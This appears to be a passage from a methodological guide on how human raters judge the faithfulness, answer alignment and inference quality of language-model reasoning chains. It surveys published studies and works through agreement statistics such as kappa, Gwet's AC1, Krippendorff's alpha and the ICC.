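Many studies ask raters for one score out of five instead of a judgment on each claim. Raters who agree about every claim could still give different scores. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026) defines each score unusually clearly, but the kidney chain fits two of the definitions. It fits a 1 because it "contradicts the context directly", and a 3 because it has some connection to the note but includes an unsupported claim.

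Such scores can also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two models details of patients with low back pain and asked for possible diagnoses. Three senior orthopedic surgeons, who didn't know which model had written each explanation, scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. On groundedness, DeepSeek averaged 4.88 and ChatGPT 4.87, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.30. Scores for understanding and reasoning were lower and differed more, with ChatGPT averaging 4.55 and DeepSeek 4.14.

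The surgeons agreed fairly well on groundedness, with intraclass correlations of 0.78 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. They therefore seem to have judged many of the same explanations slightly weaker. But a score of 4 doesn't show whether the explanation dropped a hedge or invented a symptom. The definition of groundedness also covered "factually incorrect clinical content", so a false general statement could lower the score even if the model reported the patient's details accurately.

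Both models may have been faithful to short, structured case descriptions, in which case the high scores are correct. But those scores don't show that the diagnoses were safe. Among 80 patients with cancer, infection or a fracture, DeepSeek made 28 errors that could have delayed proper care, and ChatGPT made 16. A model can report every symptom accurately and still miss a cancer, particularly when the diagnosis depends on laboratory tests it wasn't given.

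With claim labels, Ma and colleagues could have counted each model's misreported details and identified the corresponding passages. They might also have found faults that the scores did not show, as happened with claim-by-claim checking of the informed-consent texts described earlier. If checking every claim is too expensive, researchers could collect overall scores for all the chains and check the claims in a random subset, including chains that scored 5.

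## Rating whether the reasoning supports the answer, and whether its inferences hold

A reasoning chain can represent its source text accurately and still conflict with the model's answer or contain a bad inference. Raters easily confuse these two faults because in both cases the reasoning fails to "support" something. To rate reasoning-answer alignment, the rater compares the chain's conclusion with the model's answer, whereas rating inference quality means checking the steps that lead to the conclusion and ignoring the stated answer.

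### Comparing the chain with the answer

To rate alignment, the rater writes down the answer the chain argues for and compares it with the answer the model gave, whether or not either is correct. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from models that answer questions about images. In one, the model argued that a bus was closer to a traffic cone than a trailer was and answered "bus", which was wrong but matched its reasoning. In the other, the model argued that a room had one curtain but chose the option for two, so its answer conflicted with its reasoning even though it was correct.

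Many chains end with a plain statement of their conclusion, so the comparison takes seconds. Raters need rules for the others:

- **Different wording.** In multiple-choice questions, treat an option's letter and its text as the same answer. A one-word answer to a long chain isn't a mismatch if the word is what the chain concluded.
- **Changes of mind.** Use the last conclusion that the chain hasn't withdrawn. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, a benchmark of reasoning faithfulness, are stricter and accept a change only if the later text identifies what was wrong with the earlier reasoning. Suppose the kidney chain had ended with "Actually, contrast is likeliest" and no explanation. They would call that inconsistent. Under the rubric above, alignment would be a match, but the new last step would fail on inference quality because nothing supports it.
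- **No clear conclusion.** Mark alignment as open. Han and colleagues have a similar "I don't know" category for reasoning that wavers or never commits.
- **No reasoning.** If the model gives an answer without any reasoning, leave alignment unrated and count these cases separately.

Studies disagree about how to rate an answer given without reasoning. Zhao and colleagues instructed a model judge to count such an answer as consistent, while Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, counts it as inconsistent. A model that often skips its reasoning would therefore get a higher consistency score in the first study than in the second.

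Santano argues that this kind of consistency is worth checking because the check requires only a transcript. To test causal faithfulness, researchers have to intervene, for instance by adding a misleading hint to the prompt, which they can't do with existing transcripts. If the reasoning and the answer conflict, the reasoning is a poor guide to the answer, whatever the cause, but Santano acknowledges that agreement doesn't establish causal faithfulness.

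Santano's idea of inconsistency is broader than a conflict between chain and answer, however. It has six types, which the rubric above would treat differently:

| Santano's type | What the rater sees | Rating under the rubric above |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning reversal | The chain concludes one thing and the model answers another | Alignment: conflict |
| Contradictory reasoning | The chain argues in incompatible directions | Alignment: open, unless the chain settles on one answer |
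| Apparent confusion | The chain doesn't build towards any conclusion | Alignment: open |
| Absent reasoning | The chain restates the question or is empty | Not rated |
| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores points that the chain raised | Alignment: match, if the answer is still the chain's conclusion |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The chain is too thin for such a specific answer | Inference quality: overreaches or fails |

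These definitions strongly affect the results. Santano had a model classify transcripts from three safety evaluations and found inconsistency rates from 0% to 26%, depending on the test and the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, mostly because of perfunctory reasoning. But the transcripts contained only summaries of Gemini's reasoning, so the summarizer may have made it look perfunctory.

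In another flagged case, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning settled on "a brief refusal", and its answer was one. The classifier flagged the case because the reasoning had also mentioned offering some general remarks. A human rater using the rubric above would mark this as a match. To measure how often models answer against their own reasoning, researchers should count only cases where the answer conflicts with the reasoning.

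### How well raters agree about alignment

Zhao and colleagues had eight annotators judge whether 600 answers were consistent with the reasoning that preceded them. Two open models, ViGoRL and SpaceR, answered two sets of questions about images under three conditions: normally, with a misleading first sentence inserted into the reasoning, and with that sentence followed by a phrase such as "but I think". The researchers sampled 50 outputs for each combination of model, question set and condition, and assigned three of the annotators at random to each output.

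All three annotators agreed on 554 of the 600 outputs (92.3%). Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters and corrects for chance, was 0.879. The majority judged 175 outputs (29%) inconsistent, so the high agreement couldn't have come from giving nearly every output the same label. Two-thirds of the outputs began with a misleading sentence, so the 29% doesn't estimate how often these models contradict themselves in normal use.

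Agreement was lowest, at 0.819, when "but I think" followed the misleading sentence, compared with 0.903 when the models answered normally. The final conclusion is probably harder to identify when a chain starts with one claim and then contradicts it. A rule about withdrawn steps should help.

The study shows that people can judge alignment very consistently when conditions are favourable. Most of the questions had a few fixed options and were about things anyone can see, such as the number of chairs in a room. Zhao and colleagues don't say how the annotators were trained or whether they knew which model had written each output. Raters will probably agree less about a clinical reasoning chain that ends "contrast is likely, though low pressure may have contributed", especially if the model's answer is also a sentence rather than an option from a list.

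### What it means for a step to follow

Raters judging inference quality, like REVEAL's annotators, set aside whether the premises are true. *BaRDa* (2023), a dataset that separates reasoning ability from factual accuracy, counts an inference as valid if a person would reasonably draw the conclusion, assuming the premises were true. When judging step 4 in the kidney case, the rater assumes that blood pressure was low, because marking the step down for the misreading in step 2 would count that error twice.

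What a person would reasonably conclude isn't always what formal logic allows. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, set out ten patterns of inference, and in six of them the two standards disagree. For example:

- "You may have cake or fruit. Therefore, you may have cake." People generally accept this, but it isn't valid in standard formal systems.
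- If someone has a duty to be truthful, it follows that they have a duty either to be truthful or to lie. This is formally valid, but people generally reject it.

These classifications come from logic, philosophy and linguistics, and the researchers didn't test them on doctors or lawyers. Still, the problem could easily arise in a rating study. If a contract allows payment "by cash or cheque", a lawyer will conclude that cash is acceptable. A rater who marks this as a failed inference because it isn't formally valid is using the wrong standard. Raters who are told only to judge whether a step is "valid" must each choose which standard to apply.

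Most conclusions in medicine and law also depend on weighing evidence, which neither standard captures well. A diagnosis can be the best one available and still be wrong, so the rater has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim being made. In law, that depends on the standard of proof, and the same evidence may be enough to win a civil case but not to convict someone. In medicine, it takes much less evidence to show that something is a possible cause than to show that it is the most likely one.

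Suppose that low blood pressure of this kind injures the kidneys in 5% of similar patients, that contrast does so in 10%, and that this patient had both low pressure and contrast. Low pressure can injure the kidney, but contrast would be the more likely cause. If the percentages were swapped, low pressure would be more likely. Steps 1 to 3 of the kidney chain would be the same in both cases, so they can't establish which cause is more likely.

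### Checking each inference

For each step that draws a conclusion, the rater can ask three questions:

1. **Does the conclusion follow?** Assume that the facts in the earlier steps are true, and ask whether someone who accepted them could reasonably reject the conclusion.
2. **Is a premise missing?** If there is a gap, write down the sentence that would close it. "Creatinine rose, so the kidneys are working less well" depends on the unstated premise that the kidneys normally clear creatinine. Specialists would accept that premise, so the step holds. If they would dispute the premise, the step overreaches. If the premise is false and nothing else supports the conclusion, the step fails.
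3. **Did the chain weigh the alternatives?** Ask this only when the conclusion claims to beat its rivals, as "likeliest", "best" and "only" do. Count the alternatives that the source text raises or that a specialist listed before seeing any chains. Without this limit, a strict rater can always think of one more disease.

Writing down the missing premise takes time, but it makes specialists notice gaps they would otherwise fill in automatically. It also gives raters something specific to discuss when they disagree. One may think the premise is obvious and another may think it is false, and they can't discover this by comparing their scores.

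Step 4 of the kidney chain is missing the premise that nothing else was likelier to have injured this patient's kidneys. A specialist would dispute that premise because the note mentions contrast, so the step overreaches. The rater will also have recorded contrast as an omission when checking the chain against the note. Both records are useful, but researchers shouldn't count them as two errors because they describe the same oversight.

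The table shows how the ratings change with different final answers and different reasoning. The reference answer is contrast throughout.

| How the chain ends | Stated answer | Correct? | Alignment | Last inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure can injure the kidney, so it is the likeliest cause | Contrast | Yes | Conflict | Overreaches |
| Low pressure can injure the kidney, so it is the likeliest cause | Low pressure | No | Match | Overreaches |
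| Contrast can injure the kidney, the patient had it before creatinine rose, and pressure was normal, so contrast is the likeliest cause | Contrast | Yes | Match | Holds |
| Contrast can injure the kidney, the patient had it before creatinine rose, and pressure was normal, so contrast is the likeliest cause | Low pressure | No | Conflict | Holds |
| Contrast and low pressure can both injure the kidney, so either is a possible cause | Contrast | Yes | Open | Holds |

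If raters had answered only the question "Does the reasoning support the answer?", they could have said no to every row except the third. The original chain has both a weak argument and an answer that conflicts with it, while the second row has a fault only in the argument and the fourth only in the answer.

### Why alignment is easier to judge

*RFEval* gives some evidence on how raters' agreement differs between these kinds of judgement. Han and colleagues inserted flawed arguments into models' reasoning and recorded how the models continued. Eight graduate students in AI then judged outputs from three open models, with two students per output. They identified the answer that each part of the output argued for, which Han and colleagues call its stance, and judged whether each part explicitly pointed out the inserted flaw. Cohen's kappa was 0.921 for stance and 0.700 for flaws.

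The lower figure comes from a task in which the students could see both the flawed argument and the correct answer, and only had to decide whether the model had mentioned the flaw. People who have to find flaws unaided would probably agree less.

The gap between the two kappas also exaggerates how much harder it was to label flaws than stance. When Han and colleagues compared the students' labels with a model's, they matched 95.2% of the time on stance (kappa 0.921) and 93.8% on flaws (kappa 0.703). These kappas are almost the same as those between students, so the students probably agreed with each other about equally often on both tasks. Kappa is lower for flaws mainly because one label was much more common than the other, as in the anaesthesia-risk study.

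Agreement was lower when the students judged the quality of an argument. Before the main study, they reviewed a sample of 70 inserted arguments, again in pairs. They judged whether each was misleading enough to point to a particular wrong answer, believable to a non-expert, and coherent apart from its flaw. They agreed 85.5% of the time, even though they could read an explanation of each flaw.

However, raters sometimes agree closely about whether reasoning is correct. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (Ai, He and Guo, 2026), two people labelled the reasoning in 50 outputs as correct or not fully correct, and they agreed on 96% (a kappa of 0.92). With so few outputs, the true rate could be from about 87% to 99%. The "not fully correct" label covers both invalid steps and reasoning that contradicts the final answer, so the result doesn't show which of these is easier to judge. Ai and colleagues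 were studying models that discard much of their stored reasoning to save memory. These models sometimes give an answer with no justification, which is an easy fault to spot.

Alignment is probably easier to rate than inference quality, but the evidence is only suggestive because no study here had the same people rate both on the same chains. A rater judging alignment compares two statements on the page, while a rater judging an inference has to remember the earlier steps, supply any unstated knowledge and decide how much support is enough. Careful raters can differ on each of these. Jacovi and colleagues' annotators, who judged the logic of individual steps, reached an alpha of only 0.46. A study may therefore need more raters for inference quality than for alignment.

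### Finding flaws behind a right answer

Raters who agree with each other may still miss the same flaws. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested how well people and models find them. They built the Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning dataset, which contains 1,001 mathematics solutions with right answers and deliberately flawed reasoning. The flaws are of four types:

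- **Missing premise.** The researchers removed a fact from the question but kept the solution that relies on it. Under the rubric above, this is mainly a fault in source faithfulness, since the solution uses a fact that the question doesn't give.
- **Missing step.** They deleted an essential step from the solution.
- **Shuffled steps.** They put the steps in a random order, so that some conclusions come before the steps they depend on.
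- **Circular reasoning.** They had a model write a solution that asserts the answer in academic language without deriving it.

The human test used a subset based on grade-school problems. Sun, Yeo and colleagues recruited 195 adults in the United States, all with at least a secondary education. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 means no flaws. The researchers counted any grade below 3 as detecting a flaw. Participants detected flaws in 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers and gave a 3 to 83.1% of the sound solutions. They solved 80.8% of their own problems correctly.

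These error rates would be a serious problem when flaws are rare. Suppose raters with this accuracy read 1,000 solutions that reach the right answer, 100 of them flawed. They would flag about 75 of the flawed solutions, but also about 152 of the 900 sound ones, so two out of three flags would be false. Specialists should do better than members of the public, but this study doesn't show by how much. Requiring a written reason for each flag would let researchers check for false flags.

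Participants did little better than chance at noticing missing steps. One likely reason is that readers who can do the arithmetic fill in the gap automatically. The instructions may also have contributed. The grading prompt has six worked examples, including one with shuffled steps and one with an invented premise, but none with a missing step. The rubric mentions "logical leaps" without saying how large a leap has to be to count as a fault. Raters of clinical reasoning chains need at least one example of a gap that counts as a fault and one of a gap that doesn't.

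Even a deliberate flaw can be disputed. In one problem, a child has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution cites invented principles for its answer of 20 trucks, but it also states that 20 trucks and twice as many cars add up to 60. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, which Sun, Yeo and colleagues count as an error. That is an error if a solution must derive its answer, but less clearly so if it only has to check that the answer fits, so the rubric has to specify which standard applies.

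Steps can also appear out of order in medical reasoning, because clinicians often give the diagnosis first and then argue for it. Raters shouldn't mark this as a fault. They can rate the diagnosis after reading the argument for it, and mark it down only if the argument assumes the diagnosis.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues also tested nine models on the full dataset, which includes harder problems than the ones people graded. OpenAI's o1 detected the fewest flaws (25.2%) and Claude Fable 5 the most (83.4%). Many of the models often solved the problem themselves and then checked whether the answers matched. Specialists who already know the right answer can take the same shortcut, which is another reason to withhold the model's stated answer until they have scored the steps.

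### A biomedical audit of wrong answers

Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, had four medical experts compare explanations by GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The researchers sampled 99 wrongly answered items from nine sets of biomedical questions. They divided the items between two pairs of experts, and both experts in a pair scored each of its items. The experts saw the question, the reference answer, and both models' answers with short explanations. The researchers randomly labelled the models A and B for each item.

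The experts rated the logical coherence of each explanation from 1 (illogical) to 5 (highly coherent). GPT-5 averaged 3.38 and GPT-4o 2.93, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The experts also classified each error as a hallucination, a reasoning error or a misunderstanding of the question, and judged which model was closer to being correct. Reasoning errors were the most common type for both models, at 62.4% for GPT-5 and 59.9% for GPT-4o. Reliability was high, with intraclass correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 for coherence, though these are for the average of two experts' scores, not a single expert's.

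The scores probably don't measure coherence alone. The experts could see the reference answer and had to judge which model's answer was closer to it, so they may have rated an explanation as more coherent because its answer was nearly right. That would favour GPT-5 if its wrong answers tended to be closer. High reliability doesn't rule this out, because the reference answer could have influenced all the experts in the same way.

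Hou and colleagues sampled only wrong answers, so they couldn't find right answers with bad reasoning, and their averages don't describe the models' explanations in general. It is also unclear from the paper whether both models got every sampled item wrong. If only one model got some of the items wrong, the comparison would be biased against that model.

Some of the answers marked wrong were valid. The experts found that some reference answers were outdated, mistaken or too simple, and that some questions had more than one acceptable answer. In one case, the reference diagnosis was a rise in liver enzymes caused by starvation, and GPT-5 had given the more specific "starvation-induced hepatocellular injury". None of the three error types fits an answer like that, so the error counts may include some sound reasoning.

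The paper also reports a highly significant difference between the two models' error types, but this result is hard to accept. A comparison of two models across three error types should have two degrees of freedom, but the reported test has four. Four would fit a table that cross-tabulates GPT-5's error type with GPT-4o's on the same item. A large test statistic from that table would mean that the two models' error types were related, not that the models made different kinds of errors.

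A similar audit could avoid most of these problems by including right answers as well as wrong ones and adding "no error" to the list of error types. Experts would score the explanations before seeing the reference answer, then say whether they thought that answer was correct.

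## Measuring agreement and turning ratings into a result

After several raters have labeled the same reasoning chains, researchers need to know how much the labels would change with different raters, and they need to combine the labels into a result for each model. An agreement coefficient helps with the first task, but its size depends on how common each label is, how much the chains differ and how the formula treats small disagreements, as well as on how well the raters did.

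### What each coefficient measures

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, it is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over the items.

Raters would sometimes agree even if they chose labels at random, so most coefficients correct for chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two raters:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Pe is calculated by multiplying the share of items to which rater A gave a label by the share to which rater B gave it, then adding up these products for all labels. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often. Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for three or more raters, but its Pe is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the raters' labels.

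Both of these coefficients treat every disagreement alike. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two ratings are close on an ordered scale. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the ratings, so on a five-point scale the penalty for a 4 and a 5 is one-sixteenth of the penalty for a 1 and a 5.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead of agreements:

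alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers choose how to measure the distance between two labels, so alpha works for unordered categories, points on an ordered scale and numerical scores. It also works when some raters have skipped some items, which James (2026) considers a major advantage in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures.

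Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how doctors read scans of artificial joints, gives it as:

AC1 = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Pe = Σ πq(1 − πq) / (Q − 1)

Q is the number of possible labels and πq is the share of all ratings with label q. AC2 is a weighted version for ordered scales.

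For numerical scores, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(error))

V(raters) is the variance from some raters being stricter than others. Leaving it out gives a "consistency" ICC, which doesn't fall when one rater always scores one point below another. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, list four choices behind any ICC: whether the same raters scored every item, whether they represent a larger population of raters, whether the ICC applies to one rater's scores or to an average across raters, and whether it measures agreement or consistency. Readers need to know all four to interpret an ICC.

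The following rule for choosing is based on the type of rating and the number of raters.

| Type of rating | Two raters | Three or more raters |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered labels, such as supported, absent and contradicted | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa, or alpha |
| Ordered labels, such as holds, overreaches and fails | Weighted kappa | Alpha with an ordinal distance |
| Numerical scores, such as a total out of 24 | ICC | ICC |
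| Any of these, with some ratings missing | Alpha | Alpha |
| Any labels, when one is very common | Add AC1 or AC2, and the counts | Add AC1 or AC2, and the counts |

Researchers should choose the agreement coefficient before they see the ratings, since otherwise they may pick the one that looks best. They also have to decide how to handle "cannot judge" ratings. Treating them as missing tends to raise agreement because it removes some of the hardest items, so readers need to know how often raters used them.

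### The same raw agreement, very different coefficients

In two hypothetical studies, two raters each label 100 reasoning chains as faithful or unfaithful to the source, and they agree on 96. Half the chains are faithful in the first study, and nearly all are in the second.

| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say faithful | 48 | 95 |
| Both say unfaithful | 48 | 1 |
| Only rater A says faithful | 2 | 2 |
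| Only rater B says faithful | 2 | 2 |
| Percent agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| AC1 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

In the balanced set, each rater calls 50 chains faithful, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.92. The chance term in AC1 is also 0.50, so the two coefficients are equal.

In the skewed set, each rater calls 97 chains faithful. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.942, so the raters can exceed it only slightly, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) = 0.31. For AC1, chance agreement is only 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.058, and AC1 is (0.96 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058) = 0.96.

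Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it also occurs in less extreme sets. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* modelled a range of cases and found that the paradox becomes noticeable once one label applies to more than about 60% of items. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of raters diagnosing personality disorders had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, which is commonly used to describe kappa, the first value counts as "moderate" agreement and the second as "substantial".

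The low kappa in the skewed set reflects a real problem, so it doesn't show that kappa is faulty and AC1 is right. Of the five chains that at least one rater called unfaithful, only one was called unfaithful by both. If the purpose of the study is to find unfaithful chains, these raters have hardly shown that they can agree on which chains those are. AC1 stays close to percent agreement, so it mostly reflects the 95 easy cases. Geijer and colleagues also warn against applying the Landis and Koch labels to AC1, because its values are not comparable with kappa's.

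A kappa from such a skewed set is also very imprecise. If one rater had changed one label, so that both called the same two chains unfaithful and disagreed on three, kappa would have risen from 0.31 to 0.56. The best solution is to publish the counts, so readers can see that the raters nearly always agreed but had few chances to agree about a fault.

### A real example from vascular medicine

In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 22 patient questions about vascular disease and surgery to five chatbots. Two vascular surgeons scored the 110 responses without seeing the chatbots' names. On a scale from 0 to 2 for whether a response agreed with clinical guidelines, the surgeons gave the same score to 98.2% of responses, but weighted kappa was only 0.491.

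This is because 107 of the 110 responses got the maximum final score. The published figures are consistent with both surgeons giving the top score to 107 responses and a lower score to one, and disagreeing on whether the other two deserved the top score. The 95% confidence interval for kappa ran from just below 0 to 1, so the coefficient gives almost no information about how well the surgeons could identify a poor response.

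On other scales, the same surgeons had lower exact agreement but higher kappas. For overall quality, they matched on 93.6% of responses, with a weighted kappa of 0.829. For whether a response showed its authors, sources and date, they matched on 89.1%, with a weighted kappa of 0.898. Part of the difference comes from the credit weighted kappa gives for near misses. These scores also varied more, which gave the surgeons more opportunity to show they could tell responses apart.

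Zhong and colleagues rightly conclude that their guideline scores can't establish that the responses were safe. The study needed a finer rubric or a set of responses with more faults, such as reasoning chains with planted errors; more raters would not have helped much.

### Averaging several raters

A low coefficient for single raters doesn't necessarily make a study's results unreliable, because researchers usually analyse an average. Some raters will be too generous about a given chain and others too harsh, and these errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the mean of k raters from r, the reliability of one:

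reliability of the mean = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, had five clinicians score 252 chatbot answers to questions about diabetic kidney disease. For accuracy, rated from 1 to 5, the ICC was 0.647 for one rater and 0.902 for the mean of five. The formula gives the same value for five raters: 5 × 0.647 / (1 + 4 × 0.647) = 0.902. It gives 0.79 for two raters and 0.85 for three, so each extra rater adds less than the one before.

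Studies should report both figures, because a paper that gives only the higher one can make its raters look more consistent than they are. Yu and colleagues compared models using the mean of all five raters, so 0.902 is the right figure for judging that comparison. A hospital that plans to have one clinician check each answer would need the 0.647.

Averaging also can't remove a mistake that all the raters share.

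### Human ratings as an unstable target

*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) reports the lowest rater agreement of any study here. The paper mainly examines what happens to reasoning when copies of a model debate each other, and it proposes an automatic score for how well the evidence supports a chain of reasoning. Shin planned to check this score against human ratings but abandoned the comparison after seeing how little the raters agreed.

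The raters read a model's reasoning beside the evidence the model had received. They scored the reasoning's faithfulness from 1 to 5 and marked whether it contained an unsupported claim. Ten people rated 30 items in Korean, drawn from FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. Three people rated 200 items in English from SciFact, a similar dataset of scientific claims. Two people belonged to both groups, so there were 11 raters in all.

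Fleiss' kappa for the faithfulness scores was at most 0.018 in either group. In English, observed agreement was 0.222, compared with 0.217 expected by chance. All three raters gave the same score to only 4.5% of the English items, and on 25% their scores were at least three points apart.

The two people who rated both sets also gave different average scores to each set, with shifts of 0.8 and 1.4 points. The table shows their results, with the English values calculated from the shifts Shin reports.

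| | Mean score, Korean | Mean score, English | Items flagged, Korean | Items flagged, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater H | 1.97 | 2.77 | 100% | 72.0% |
| Rater L | 4.68 | 3.28 | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Shin concludes that human ratings of faithfulness, as researchers in this field usually collect them, are not a stable target for calibrating automatic metrics. If that were true of human ratings in general, a study like the one described here would have little point, so the evidence deserves a close look.

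The shifts between languages are the weakest part. They come from two people, and the items changed along with the language. Shin writes at one point that the groups diverged on the same items, but one group rated claims from Wikipedia and the other rated scientific claims. A rater might reasonably give different average scores to two different sets of reasoning. Raters H and L were also the harshest and the most lenient of the ten Korean raters, and both moved towards the middle in English. People with extreme results on one occasion tend to have less extreme results on the next, even if nothing important has changed.

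Measured agreement also depends on the choice of coefficient. Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the scores, so it treats 4 against 5 as the same disagreement as 1 against 5. Suppose rater A gives 25 chains each of the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and rater B scores every chain exactly one point higher. They rank the chains identically but never give the same score. Unweighted kappa is −0.23, while kappa with quadratic weights is 0.71. A difference in strictness alone can therefore push an unweighted coefficient below zero. Shin's Korean raters differed greatly in strictness.

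A weighted coefficient would probably have been higher for the English group as well. If three people chose among five equally likely scores at random, their highest and lowest scores would differ by at least three points on 48% of items. Shin's raters differed by that much on 25%. Raters who avoid the ends of the scale would also have fewer large gaps, so this is only weak evidence that they agreed more than the kappa suggests.

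The yes/no question provides better evidence. In the English group, pairwise kappa ranged from −0.012 to 0.028 for the faithfulness score, but from 0.146 to 0.583 for whether the reasoning contained an unsupported claim. The same raters, reading the same items, agreed much more when they had something specific to look for. Agreement was still not good, but the improvement suggests that much of the problem lay in the five-point scale.

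The raters also had no specialist training in the task. Shin describes the rubric as calibrated against the Landis and Koch table, but that table describes kappa values and doesn't help raters decide whether a chain deserves a 3 or a 4. Rater H flagged every Korean item as containing an unsupported claim, while rater L flagged one in twenty. They almost certainly understood the question differently, and a short practice session would have revealed this before the main study.

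The study is a good warning against treating untrained people's scores on a bare five-point scale as the truth. It doesn't show that trained specialists labeling one claim at a time would do as badly, and Shin leaves open whether training, expert raters or clearer anchors would help.

### Why agreement varies so much between studies

Expert raters can still disagree. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (Burn, Zwick and colleagues, 2026), nine physicians rated 150 model-written summaries of hospital stays without knowing which model had written each one. They scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, such as accuracy, organization and usefulness, and the researchers added up the scores. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.326 (95% confidence interval 0.247 to 0.392).

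Burn and colleagues also report a Kendall's W of 0.009, where W measures how similarly raters rank items. That is implausibly low, because nine people ranking the notes at random would be expected to get a W of about 0.11 (one divided by the number of raters). Pairs of physicians preferred the same model's note 62% to 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The physicians agreed to some extent, so alpha is the more believable summary.

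At the other extreme, two physicians scored 360 diagnostic responses, each out of 24 points, in *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026). The single-rater ICC was 0.972.

| Study | Raters and preparation | What they rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin | Groups of ten and three, no specialist training | Faithfulness, 1 to 5 | Fleiss' kappa at most 0.018 |
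| Burn and colleagues | Nine physicians, written instructions only | Total of nine scores from 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.326 |
| Yu and colleagues | Five clinicians, 90 minutes of training, practice on 30 answers | Accuracy, 1 to 5 | ICC 0.647 for one rater |
| Yu and colleagues | The same five | Safe or potentially unsafe | Fleiss' kappa 0.854 |
| Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues | Two physicians, a scoring key for each case | Total out of 24 | ICC 0.972 for one rater |

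These are different coefficients for different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank raters. Other studies covered earlier fall between the extremes. REVEAL's annotators had alphas of 0.49 and 0.46, and Zhao and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 0.879 for alignment. The biomedical audit's ICCs were 0.83 to 0.94 for the average of two experts' ratings, which corresponds to about 0.71 to 0.89 for one expert's ratings.

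The most plausible explanation for the spread is how much each rater had to decide alone. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues' physicians had a key for each case listing acceptable diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the tests needed to confirm it. Yu and colleagues listed the essential points and serious errors for each question in advance. Burn and colleagues' physicians had the patient's information and a standard form but had to decide for themselves what made a note useful or well organized.

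Yu and colleagues' results support this, because the same raters, with the same training, scored all three measures. The ICC for one rater was 0.552 for empathy, 0.678 for an overall quality score, and 0.850 for a checklist of four yes/no questions about whether the answer showed its author, sources, funding and date. This suggests that raters agree more when they look for particular things, as they do when they check claims against a source text. The high figure doesn't make the checklist a better measure of quality, because anyone can see whether an answer has a date.

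An ICC also depends on how much the rated items differ, because it compares the differences between items with the differences between raters. Suppose raters' scores for a chain scatter around its true score with a variance of 1. If the true scores of the chains have a variance of 4, the ICC is 0.80. If they have a variance of 0.5, it is 0.33, even though the raters are equally careful. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues tested models of very different ability, with GPT-5 averaging about 19 points out of 24 and the Polish model Bielik about 11. In the discharge-note study, the models' median scores were all between 28 and 33 on a scale from 9 to 45. Some of the difference in agreement between the two studies may therefore be due to the models tested.

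A fixed threshold such as "above 0.6 is acceptable" is not much use for comparing such different studies. James describes growing criticism of universal cut-offs, especially for subjective tasks. A better test is whether agreement is high enough for the comparison being made. If alpha is roughly the reliability of one physician in the discharge-note study, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.81 for the average of all nine physicians' scores. That could be enough to compare models, even though one physician's score for one note would be of little use.

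### When raters disagree

When raters disagree, researchers can have another expert decide, take the majority label, average the scores or report the full spread. They should first calculate agreement from the independent ratings, because discussion and adjudication make raters look more consistent than they were.

Yu and colleagues kept every disagreement in the data. They averaged the five clinicians' accuracy scores and classified an answer as unsafe only if at least three clinicians did. By that rule, 30 of the 252 answers were unsafe.

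The errors that result from a majority rule are easy to calculate. Suppose three raters read 1,000 claims, 100 of them faulty. Each rater independently catches two-thirds of the faulty claims and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

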